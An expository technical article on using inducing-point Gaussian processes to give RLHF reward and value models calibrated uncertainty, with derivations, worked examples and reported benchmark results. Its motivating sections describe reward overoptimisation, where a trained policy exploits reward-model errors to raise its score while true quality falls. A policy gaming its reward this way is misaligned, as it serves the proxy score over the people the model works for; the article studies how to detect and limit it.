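# Inducing-point Gaussian processes for uncertainty in large reward and value models

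## Why reward and value models need uncertainty, and what a Gaussian process offers

A reward model is a learned function that scores how good an AI system's response or action is. A value model, or critic, predicts the total reward still to come from a given point in a task. Developers use both to train large language models and other agents. In their usual form, these models return a single number with no margin of error. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a margin of error with every prediction. An exact Gaussian process requires too much computation on large datasets. Inducing points, a small set of inputs that stand in for the full training set, reduce that computation. The open question is whether the margins of error remain trustworthy on the kind of data from which reward and value models learn.

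### Reward models, value models and human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method for goals that people find easier to recognise than to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, called the "policy", so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Developers can do without a learned reward when a program can check the answer, as is often the case for mathematics and code, but no such program exists for tone or helpfulness.

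The usual reward model is a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a score $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The training data contain choices and no scores, so an assumption has to connect the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which one response beats another with a probability that depends only on the difference between their rewards:

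$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ the loss is

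$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Developers minimise the average loss over all comparisons, usually in a single pass through the data to limit overfitting.

A value model has a different job. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, the value of the state $s_t$ is

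$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, s_t\Big].$$

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and practitioners normally set $\gamma$ to 1. Some value models also take an action as input. Training consists of running the policy, adding up the reward it collects, and fitting the value model to those totals by ordinary regression. The targets therefore shift whenever the policy changes, whereas a reward model's comparisons usually stay fixed. Lambert describes the value model's main use as a baseline, since the training algorithm reinforces whatever earned more than the value model predicted. Several newer algorithms drop the value model to save memory.

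### Why a single score misleads

Preference data are scarce compared with the text that language models learn from. Reward models typically train on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025). With so little data, reward models trained in the same way can score the same response differently. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test collection. Scores were on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance in the preferred response's score ranged from 3.81 on ordinary chat to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points.

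Much of that spread is harmless, because each model can carry its own constant offset, which cancels when two responses are compared. For the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response, the median variance fell to 1.38 on chat and 0.01 on reasoning. The disagreement that matters is therefore smaller than the spread in raw scores, and it varies greatly across inputs.

Scarcity does more damage because training moves the policy away from responses like those in the comparisons and towards whatever scores highly. Some responses score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. This leads to reward overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term only when true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from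 overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy has got better at earning a score that no longer tracks the goal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of overoptimization. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, because human labels were too expensive. Gao et al. trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting distribution. The gold score therefore rises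 until $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

True reward can fall as the proxy score rises if the amount of noise in the score differs from one response to the next. Noise alone isn't enough. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, true reward keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true reward by half a point. In an invented example where the noise does differ, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores 99 responses in 100 exactly but adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the other one. Responses with a score of 2 then have an average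 true quality of 1.97. The average drops to 1.08 at a score of 4 and 0.52 at a score of 5, because nearly all responses that score so high do so because of noise. A model that could flag the noisy responses would remove the problem.

Banerjee and colleagues make the same point with a simulated choice among three options. The worst option has the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes looks best. A policy that trusted the estimates did worse than uniform random choice in 39 percent of runs, compared with 0.15 percent for a policy that also accounted for the variances. However, the simulation supplied the correct variances, while a real system has to estimate them, which is most of the difficulty.

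Collecting more comparisons is the obvious alternative, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove, for a model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain in true reward grows at most like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, although for their smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Over that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by about 40 percent. The proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to pick the pairs for labelling, and they leave the case where someone does for future work.

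### What the uncertainty is for

An uncertainty attached to each score has three uses. The first is choosing what to label, so that annotators spend their time on the comparisons about which the model has most to learn. The second is penalising doubtful scores. The training algorithm replaces $r$ with $r - \beta u$, where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, or discards the most doubtful samples. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, reviews work in which these two uses are common. The third is passing hard cases to a better judge, such as a person or a larger and more expensive model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in language-model agents, which answer from memory when uncertainty is low and call an outside tool when it is high.

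Some of these uses need better estimates than others. For labelling, and mostly for passing cases on, a sensible ranking from most to least doubtful is enough. A penalty also depends on the size of $u$. A developer can tune $\beta$ to correct an error that is the same everywhere, but not a $u$ that is too small specifically where the policy moves.

The kind of uncertainty matters too. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes themselves, such as disagreement among raters. If $Y$ is the outcome of a comparison (1 if the first response wins, 0 otherwise) and $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward model, the total variance splits into the two parts:

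$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

A reward model that returns only a win probability can give 0.5 for two comparisons with different kinds of uncertainty. In the first, raters are known to split evenly, so all of the variance of 0.25 is aleatoric and another label would add no information. In the second, the true probability is either 0.05 or 0.95, and the data do not yet show which. The total variance is again 0.25, but 0.2025 of it is epistemic, and a few labels would almost settle which value is correct.

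Under the standard Bradley-Terry assumption, the reward function is fixed and only the choice is random, so uncertainty about the reward is purely epistemic. *RewardUQ* adopts this view. Some other researchers also treat the reward as noisy, in which case part of the uncertainty about a score would remain however much data we had.

### Calibration and coverage

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the comparisons with a predicted win probability of 70 percent, the first response should win 70 percent. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_J$ and averages the gaps,

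$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_j - \text{mean prediction in } B_j\,\big|.$$

Coverage is how often a stated interval contains the true value. A 95 percent interval should contain it 95 times in 100.

A model can pass the calibration test and still have useless intervals. Suppose that in half of 1,000 comparisons the first response has a true win probability of 0.9, and in the other half it has a probability of 0.5. A model that cannot distinguish the two halves predicts 0.7 for every comparison, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.72. The first response wins about 700 times, so the calibration error is close to zero, but coverage is also zero because none of the intervals contains the true probability. Widening every interval to run from 0 to 1 raises coverage to 100 percent, but the intervals are still useless. Coverage should therefore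 be reported with the width of the intervals.

The calibration measure for bounds in *RewardUQ* would not catch either failure. It penalizes an upper bound only when the bound falls below the observed frequency in its bin, and a lower bound only when it lies above that frequency. In this example, the narrow intervals and the ones that cover everything both get an error of about zero. Real preference data also record only which response won, not the true probability of winning or the true reward, so a direct test of coverage needs simulated data or many raters on each pair. Value models are easier to check if the policy can be rerun many times from the same state, because those runs give an estimate of the true expected return.

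### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The modeller specifies a mean, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, the function that sets how strongly the values at two inputs go together. Here $x$ stands for whatever the model takes as input, which for a reward model means prompt and response together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

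$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the function before any data and $\ell$ is the lengthscale, which fixes how far apart inputs can be and still inform each other. At a distance of one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, and at three it is 0.01. A variant gives every input dimension its own lengthscale, so that fitting can switch off dimensions that do not matter.

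Functions drawn from this kernel are infinitely smooth, which is a strong assumption about human preferences. The Matérn family relaxes it. With its smoothness parameter at $5/2$, and $d$ for the distance between the inputs, the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = s^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt5\,d}{\ell} + \frac{5d^2}{3\ell^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt5\,d}{\ell}\right),$$

and functions drawn from it have only two derivatives. The correlation falls faster at short range and has a longer tail.

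Now suppose there are $N$ observations $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the $N \times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each of them. The posterior, meaning the distribution of $f(x_*)$ once the data are in, is then exactly Gaussian. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give its mean and variance:

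$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

In the mean, $(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$ gives each training point a weight that accounts for noise and for overlap between points. Multiplying by $k_*$ sums these weights, counting nearby points most. In the variance, $k(x_*,x_*)$ is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the subtracted term is how much the data reduce it. The result is the epistemic uncertainty. Predicting a new noisy observation also requires adding $\sigma^2$ for the aleatoric uncertainty.

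A single observation shows the behaviour. With $s^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a squared-exponential kernel and an observed value of 2:

| Distance from the observation, in lengthscales | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction returns to zero and its variance returns to its prior value. This is useful when a policy drifts towards unfamiliar responses, provided the kernel measures distance in the right way. A response can be close to the training data by that measure and still exploit a flaw in the reward model that no comparison exposed.

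For fixed kernel settings, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie and how noisy their labels are, not on the observed values $y$. Surprising labels can therefore widen the intervals only by changing the settings, which modellers normally choose by maximising the marginal likelihood (the probability of the data averaged over all functions under the prior).

A GP also gives the posterior covariance $v(a,b)$ between the values at two inputs, and hence the uncertainty of a difference:

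$$\mathrm{Var}[f(a)-f(b)] = v(a) + v(b) - 2\,v(a,b).$$

For rewards, the uncertainty in the difference between two scores is what matters, because comparisons determine only differences. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.9. Treating the scores as independent would give 2.8.

### The price, and two questions for the evidence

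Inducing points are used to avoid building the full kernel matrix $K$, because the memory it needs grows with the square of $N$ and the time to factorise it grows with the cube. For $N = 100{,}000$, a dense matrix has $10^{10}$ entries, which take 80 GB in double precision, and factorising it takes on the order of $10^{15}$ operations. A modern data-centre processor can do this in minutes, but choosing the kernel settings means repeating the factorisation at every step of the search. The largest training set in *RewardUQ* has about 273,000 comparisons, and a matrix with a row for each would need roughly 600 GB.

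Making the computation practical leaves two doubts about the result. The first is whether the variance is still reliable when inputs have thousands of dimensions, as the internal state of a large network does. The table above has one input and one distance that matters. If a few thousand coordinates vary more or less independently, nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart, and a small change in the lengthscale can turn every new response from familiar to unknown.

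The formulas for $m$ and $v$ apply only when the likelihood, the assumed probability of the data given the function's values, is Gaussian, which requires noisy numerical observations. Returns for a value model at least have that form, but a Bradley-Terry comparison has one of two outcomes, so the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Benavoli and Azzimonti list the main substitutes for the general case: a Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak, two families of iterative approximation, and random sampling. The information gained from a comparison also depends on the scores, because a result that was nearly certain beforehand adds little. An interval from such a model is affected by the error of this approximation and any error from the inducing points, and only tests can show whether it still covers the truth at its stated rate.

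## How inducing points make a Gaussian process affordable

With inducing points, a Gaussian process trained on 100,000 points can use all the observations to help determine the function's values at a small set of inputs, then predict everywhere else from those values. The least computationally demanding alternative is to keep 500 of the training points and discard the rest. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Lin, 2025) quotes a long-standing objection to this method, that a model cannot estimate its uncertainty realistically if it ignores most of its data.

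### The approximation

Let $Z = \{z_1, \dots, z_M\}$ be the inducing inputs. They lie in the same space as the training inputs but need not be among them. Let $u$ be the unknown function values at $Z$, and $f$ the unknown values at the $N$ training inputs. The matrix $K_{ff}$ (the $K$ of the exact formulas) holds the kernel values between training inputs, $K_{uu}$ holds those between inducing inputs, and $K_{fu}$, with transpose $K_{uf}$, holds those between training and inducing inputs.

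Under a Gaussian process, $f$ and $u$ are jointly Gaussian. Anyone who knew $u$ would therefore have a Gaussian distribution for $f$:

$$p(f \mid u) = \mathcal{N}\big(K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}u,\; K_{ff} - Q_{ff}\big), \qquad Q_{ff} = K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}.$$

The mean interpolates between the inducing values. The covariance $K_{ff} - Q_{ff}$ is the uncertainty that would remain about the training values if $u$ were known, and it is zero if every training input is also an inducing input. The model is still exact at this point, because $u$ consists of the function's own values at the inducing inputs.

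The approximation comes with the data. The exact posterior is $p(f \mid u, y)\,p(u \mid y)$. The sparse variational Gaussian process (SVGP), which Michalis Titsias introduced in 2009, replaces it with

$$q(f,u) = p(f \mid u)\,q(u), \qquad q(u) = \mathcal{N}(m, S).$$

The first factor no longer depends on the labels $y$, so the data can inform the estimate of the function only through the $M$ values in $u$.

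To predict at a new input $x_*$, let $k_*$ be the vector of its $M$ kernel values with the inducing inputs. Averaging over $q(u)$ gives the predictive mean and variance:

$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top K_{uu}^{-1} m, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top K_{uu}^{-1}k_* + k_*^\top K_{uu}^{-1} S K_{uu}^{-1} k_*.$$

The variance is its prior value, minus the reduction that knowing $u$ exactly would give, plus a term for the uncertainty in $u$. Far from every inducing input, $k_*$ is close to zero and the prediction returns to the prior, even where training data are plentiful.

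### The objective and two ways to maximise it

Variational inference chooses $m$ and $S$ so that $q$ is as close as possible to the exact posterior, measured by KL divergence. Nobody can compute that divergence directly without the posterior, but a simple identity gets round the problem:

$$\log p(y) = \text{ELBO} + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(f,u)\,\|\,p(f,u \mid y)\big].$$

The left side, the log marginal likelihood, does not depend on $q$. Raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO is the average, under $q$, of

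$$\log \frac{p(y \mid f)\,p(f \mid u)\,p(u)}{p(f \mid u)\,q(u)}.$$

The factor $p(f \mid u)$ appears above and below the line and cancels, which removes the $N \times N$ matrix from the calculation. If each observation depends on one function value, this leaves

$$\text{ELBO} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q(f_i)}\big[\log p(y_i \mid f_i)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big].$$

The sum measures the fit to the observations, and the last term penalises moving $q(u)$ away from the prior. Modellers usually choose the kernel settings, the noise variance and $Z$ by maximising the same quantity.

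With Gaussian noise the best $q(u)$ has a closed form. Writing $\Lambda = K_{uu} + \sigma^{-2}K_{uf}K_{fu}$,

$$m = \sigma^{-2}K_{uu}\Lambda^{-1}K_{uf}\,y, \qquad S = K_{uu}\Lambda^{-1}K_{uu}.$$

Putting these back into the ELBO gives the 2009 bound, known as the collapsed bound because $m$ and $S$ have disappeared from it:

$$\mathcal{F} = \log \mathcal{N}\big(y \mid 0,\, Q_{ff} + \sigma^2 I\big) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_{ff} - Q_{ff}\big).$$

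The first term is the log probability of the data if $Q_{ff}$ were the true covariance. The second, the trace term, sums the variance that the inducing points leave unexplained at the training inputs.

Computing the collapsed bound requires Gaussian noise and the whole dataset at every step. James Hensman and colleagues removed the need for the whole dataset in 2013 and the need for Gaussian noise in 2015. They kept $m$ and $S$ as explicit parameters and maximised the ELBO by gradient steps. The first part of the ELBO is a sum over observations, so it can be estimated without bias by summing over a random batch of $B$ observations and multiplying by $N/B$. Each term is an average over a single Gaussian variable, which is easy to compute numerically for almost any likelihood, so the method can handle preference data. However, the optimiser now has to find $m$ and $S$ itself, which for $M =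 500$ means 125,750 numbers, and until it has found them the bound is looser than the collapsed one.

### What it costs

The table gives rough operation counts, without constant factors, for $N = 100{,}000$, $M = 500$ and batches of 1,000. A fit is counted as 10,000 optimisation steps, the number Titsias (2025) used on medium-sized datasets in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*.

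| | One step | One fit | Largest matrix | Variance at one new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | $N^3 = 10^{15}$ | $10^{19}$ | 80 GB | $N^2 = 10^{10}$ |
| SVGP, collapsed bound | $NM^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.4 GB | $M^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{5}$ |
| SVGP, minibatches | $BM^2 + M^3 = 3.8 \times 10^{8}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{12}$ | 4 MB | $M^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{5}$ |

One pass through the data in minibatches takes about as much computation as one or two steps with the collapsed bound. Minibatching is more efficient because it makes a hundred parameter updates in that pass instead of one, and because it needs much less memory.

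Fast queries matter as much as fast fitting, because reinforcement learning queries the reward model on every response it samples. Here inducing points reduce the computation for the variance by a factor of $(N/M)^2 = 40{,}000$, and the mean needs 500 multiplications instead of 100,000.

These counts leave out the operations needed to compute the kernel values. If inputs have 4,000 dimensions, computing the 500 kernel values for one query takes about two million operations, eight times as many as the matrix algebra. The ratio is the same for a step with the collapsed bound.

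### One observation and one inducing point

A small example, worked by hand, shows how the approximation affects the variance. It uses a squared-exponential kernel with unit lengthscale and unit variance, noise variance 0.1, one observation $y = 1$ at $x = 1$, and one inducing point at 0.

The kernel value between 0 and 1 is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, and its square is 0.368. The exact posterior variance is $1 - 0.368/1.1 = 0.666$ at $x = 0$ and $1 - 1/1.1 = 0.091$ at $x = 1$. The approximation has $\Lambda = 1 + 0.368/0.1 = 4.68$, so $S = 1/4.68 = 0.214$. Its predictive variance at $x = 0$ is $S = 0.214$, because the first two terms cancel. At $x = 1$ it is $1 - 0.368 + 0.368 \times 0.214 = 0.711$.

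| | Exact | SVGP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at $x = 0$ (the inducing point) | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| Variance at $x = 0$ | 0.666 | 0.214 |
| Mean at $x = 1$ (the observation) | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Variance at $x = 1$ | 0.091 | 0.711 |

The approximation is overconfident at the inducing point and much too uncertain at the only location with data. A sparse approximation can therefore lose information and still understate uncertainty.

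The approximation is overconfident because it drops $K_{ff} - Q_{ff}$ when computing the posterior over $u$. Given $u$, the observation $y$ varies around $0.607u$ because of the noise, with variance 0.1, and the part of $f(1)$ that $u$ does not determine, with variance $1 - 0.368 = 0.632$. The exact posterior includes both, so the precision of $u$ (one over its variance) is $1 + 0.368/0.732 = 1.50$, which gives a variance of 0.666. The approximation includes only the noise, which gives a precision of 4.68. It therefore treats $y$ as a far more accurate measurement of $u$ than it is, which is also why the mean at 0 overshoots to 1.30, above the only observed value. The missing 0.632 still appears in the objective's trace term, but that term does not contain $u$, so it cannot widen $q(u)$.

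The approximate variance is too large because the approximation drops $y$ from $p(f \mid u, y)$. Once $y$ is known, the variance of $f(1)$ given $u$ should fall from 0.632 to $(1/0.632 + 1/0.1)^{-1} = 0.086$, but the approximation leaves it unchanged. Uncertainty about $u$ then adds 0.005 in the exact case and 0.079 in the approximate one, which gives the 0.091 and 0.711 in the table.

*Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (Rossi et al., 2020) points out that for fixed settings these predictions are identical to those of an older method, the deterministic training conditional, and that researchers have found them less accurate than those of the fully independent training conditional (FITC). FITC keeps the missing 0.632 as extra noise on the observation. In this example it therefore gets the variance at $x = 0$ exactly right, but it gives 0.877 at $x = 1$, which is worse than SVGP. Lin describes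 more recent methods that, unlike SVGP, are guaranteed never to give a variance smaller than the exact one.

For rewards, the uncertainty of a difference matters more than that of a single score, and the approximation's errors for single scores do not carry over to differences in any simple way. The variance of $f(0) - f(1)$ is 0.646 exactly and 0.665 under the approximation, so the errors nearly cancel. For the difference between $f(0)$ and the value at a distant input, the exact variance is 1.67 and the approximate variance is 1.21.

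Both errors shrink as $K_{ff} - Q_{ff}$ shrinks. Moving the inducing point to $x = 1$ would make the approximation exact everywhere. Exactness is generally not possible with far fewer inducing points than data points, and how many are enough to keep the errors small is a theoretical question.

### Why the noise estimate comes out too high

The example fixed the noise variance $\sigma^2$, but in practice we estimate it by maximising the bound. The trace term distorts that estimate. It equals the unexplained variance divided by $2\sigma^2$, which is $0.632/0.2 = 3.16$ in the example, so an optimiser can reduce it by placing the inducing points better or by raising $\sigma^2$.

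Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, show that the bound tends to overestimate the noise for this reason, and that the data-fit part of the first term also pushes the estimate up. With only $M$ inducing points, $Q_{ff}$ cannot reproduce all the variation in $y$, so the remainder is treated as noise. In the one-observation example, with the kernel held fixed, the exact marginal likelihood is highest at a noise variance of zero and the bound is highest at 1.59. A single data point is an extreme case, but overestimation is typical. FITC instead underestimates the noise, and Bauer and colleagues found that it could shrink the noise variance to practically zero even though its mean prediction missed some of the data points.

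Inflated noise causes the model to count some epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. A value model would then treat a learnable pattern in the returns as chance, and a developer using it to decide where to gather more data would look elsewhere. The inflation also widens $q(u)$, because each observation counts for less. At a noise variance of 1.59, the variance at the inducing point is 0.81, above the correct value of 0.666 for the true noise. The overconfidence in the table may therefore disappear or reverse once the model has fitted its own noise, so the net error is hard to predict from the formulas alone. A Bradley-Terry likelihood has no $\sigma^2$ to inflate, so the same pressure would presumably reduce the kernel variance instead, making rewards look more alike than they are.

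### Where to put the inducing points

Adding an inducing point never worsens the best achievable bound, so the bound alone gives no reason to stop before there is one for every data point. The available compute normally determines how many to use, and the main practical decision is where to place them.

The most popular way to choose inducing points, according to *Adaptive Inducing Points Selection for Gaussian Processes* (Galy-Fajou and Opper, 2021), is to run k-means clustering on the training inputs and use the cluster centres. The centres generally cover the data well, but several can fall close together in a dense region, where the extra ones add almost nothing. K-means also needs many passes over the whole dataset. For a reward model, the centres will lie mostly where training responses are concentrated. Unusual labelled responses may be far from any centre, and the model's uncertainty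 about them will then be as high as if they had no labels.

Greedy methods add one point at a time. Titsias originally proposed trying a few random training points each round and keeping the one that raised the bound most. Galy-Fajou and Opper say that this gets close to the best set but needs a huge amount of computation, and it works only when the collapsed bound exists, which excludes preference data. A faster rule adds the training input with the largest remaining variance $k_{ii} - q_{ii}$, where $k_{ii}$ and $q_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of $K_{ff}$ and $Q_{ff}$. Each addition lowers the trace term, and the whole search takes on the order of $NM^2$ operations. However, this rule tends to pick outliers, since an isolated point always has a large remaining variance. The ranking also depends on the current kernel settings, so a poor early lengthscale gives a poor set. And if nearly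 all inputs are about equally far apart, as can happen in thousands of dimensions, the rule gives little basis for choosing between them.

Galy-Fajou and Opper propose an even simpler method for data that arrive in a stream, which adds a new input to $Z$ if its kernel value with every existing inducing point is below a threshold. In a three-dimensional toy problem with 200 training points, this method kept 10 inducing points, compared with 50 for the k-means version and 1,000 for a regular grid. They acknowledge that outliers are a problem for this method too, and that the number of inducing points grows as the lengthscale shrinks or the dimension rises.

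One can also learn the coordinates of $Z$ by gradient ascent on the ELBO. With the kernel settings fixed, any change that raises the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the exact posterior. But the optimization is difficult because 500 inducing points in 4,000 dimensions have two million coordinates. Distant data also have almost no effect on an inducing point, since the squared-exponential kernel falls to about four millionths at five lengthscales. In a toy time series with a gap, Galy-Fajou and Opper found that the inducing points failed to cross the gap when new data appeared on the other side, and predictions there suffered. A value model could have the same problem when its policy moves into a new region.

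Uhrenholt, Charvet and Jensen (2020), in *Probabilistic Selection of Inducing Points in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, let the model choose the number as well. They put a prior on the set of inducing points,

$$p(Z) \propto e^{-\alpha |Z|^2},$$

where $|Z|$ is the number of points, squared because the cost of a prediction grows with the square. Each candidate from a fixed list gets its own probability of inclusion, and training adjusts these probabilities along with everything else. Starting from 80 candidates, the model kept fewer as the authors increased the noise, the smoothness of the function or the clustering of the inputs, which is the right response in all three cases. On Kin8nm, a small robot-arm dataset, they tried all 100 combinations of sizes for a model with two layers of Gaussian processes. Their method found settings on the best available trade-off between accuracy and speed without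 that search.

The method still needs someone to set $\alpha$, and it estimates gradients by random sampling, so they are noisy and each step takes several times as much computation. The model could also end up with too few inducing points, because a higher noise estimate leads it to keep fewer points, and having fewer points raises the noise estimate. Uhrenholt and colleagues do not test this risk.

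### The tighter bounds of 2025

Two papers in 2025 traced the inflated noise back to the assumption that $q(f \mid u)$ equals the prior conditional $p(f \mid u)$, and relaxed it in the same way. Titsias, and Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, keep the mean of that distribution but let the data shrink its covariance:

$$q(f \mid u) = \mathcal{N}\big(K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}u,\; (K_{ff}-Q_{ff})^{1/2}\, V\, (K_{ff}-Q_{ff})^{1/2}\big),$$

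where $V$ is diagonal with one positive entry $v_i$ per training point. Setting every $v_i$ to 1 recovers the old method. With Gaussian noise the best value is $v_i = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + k_{ii} - q_{ii})$, which is below 1 wherever the inducing points leave something unexplained. Let $a_i$ be that unexplained variance, $k_{ii} - q_{ii}$, divided by the noise variance. Substituting the best $v_i$ changes only the penalty in the collapsed bound:

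$$\tfrac12 \sum_i a_i \quad \text{becomes} \quad \tfrac12 \sum_i \log(1 + a_i).$$

Since $\log(1+a_i)$ is never larger than $a_i$, the new bound is at least as tight, and it takes the same amount of computation. The logarithm also grows much more slowly than $a_i$ as $\sigma^2$ shrinks, so inflating the noise improves the bound less. In the one-observation example, the penalty falls from 3.16 to 1.00, and the bound rises from −4.77 to −2.60, against a true log marginal likelihood of −1.42. The noise variance that maximises the bound falls from 1.59 to 1.33, still far from the exact answer of zero.

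The new $q(f \mid u)$ would also correct part of the predictive variance. In the example, it would lower the variance at the observation from 0.711 to 0.165. The variance at the inducing point would stay at 0.214, which is overconfident, because the best $q(u)$ is the same as before. But computing the full predictive variance at a new input brings back the $N^3$ computation, so both papers train with the new bound and predict with the old formula. Any gain in their main experiments therefore comes from better kernel and noise settings.

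Bui and colleagues checked on three small datasets whether leaving out the correction does harm, and found the same test scores to within 0.01 with and without it. On the largest, pumadyn32nm, leaving it out cut prediction time from 21 seconds to 0.05. However, the model's root mean squared error on that dataset was 1.00 and its test log-likelihood was −1.42. If the targets were standardised, as they usually are, a model that predicted the average everywhere would get exactly these scores. The dataset is therefore probably a poor test of how leaving out the correction affects the variance.

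Titsias measured the gains on three datasets with roughly 10,000 training points each, small enough to fit the exact Gaussian process for comparison. The metric is test log-likelihood, the average log probability density the model assigns to held-out outcomes. Higher is better, and errors in the predicted mean or variance lower it.

| Dataset | Exact GP | Old bound, $M = 1{,}024$ | New bound, $M = 1{,}024$ | Old bound, $M = 2{,}048$ | New bound, $M = 2{,}048$ |
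|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol | 1.089 | 0.821 | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.998 |
| Bike | 3.105 | 2.176 | 2.326 | 2.337 | 2.511 |
| Elevators | −0.386 | −0.387 | −0.387 | −0.387 | −0.387 |

With 1,024 inducing points, the new bound closes 37 percent of the gap to the exact model on Pol and 16 percent on Bike. Doubling the number of inducing points under the old bound does somewhat better on both, but takes around four times as much computation per step. Elevators has no gap to close because the inducing points already explain nearly all the variance.

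The improvement is less impressive on larger datasets. Titsias used minibatches to train on eight datasets with between 25,600 and 1.3 million training points. With 2,048 inducing points, the score on Kin40k rose from 0.237 to 0.286, but it changed by at most 0.006 on the other seven and fell slightly on one of those. Bui and colleagues report similar results on their own eight regression datasets, with significant gains on three and equal or slightly better results on five. None of Titsias's eight datasets has more than 90 input dimensions, so his results are little evidence of how the method would perform on features from a large network.

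With a non-Gaussian likelihood, a separate $v_i$ for every point would bring back the $N^3$ computation. Titsias therefore uses one shared value, and Bui and colleagues use a formula with a single shared parameter plus an approximation. Bui and colleagues report substantial gains on MNIST, which is closer to preference data than any of the regressions because it involves classifying handwritten digits.

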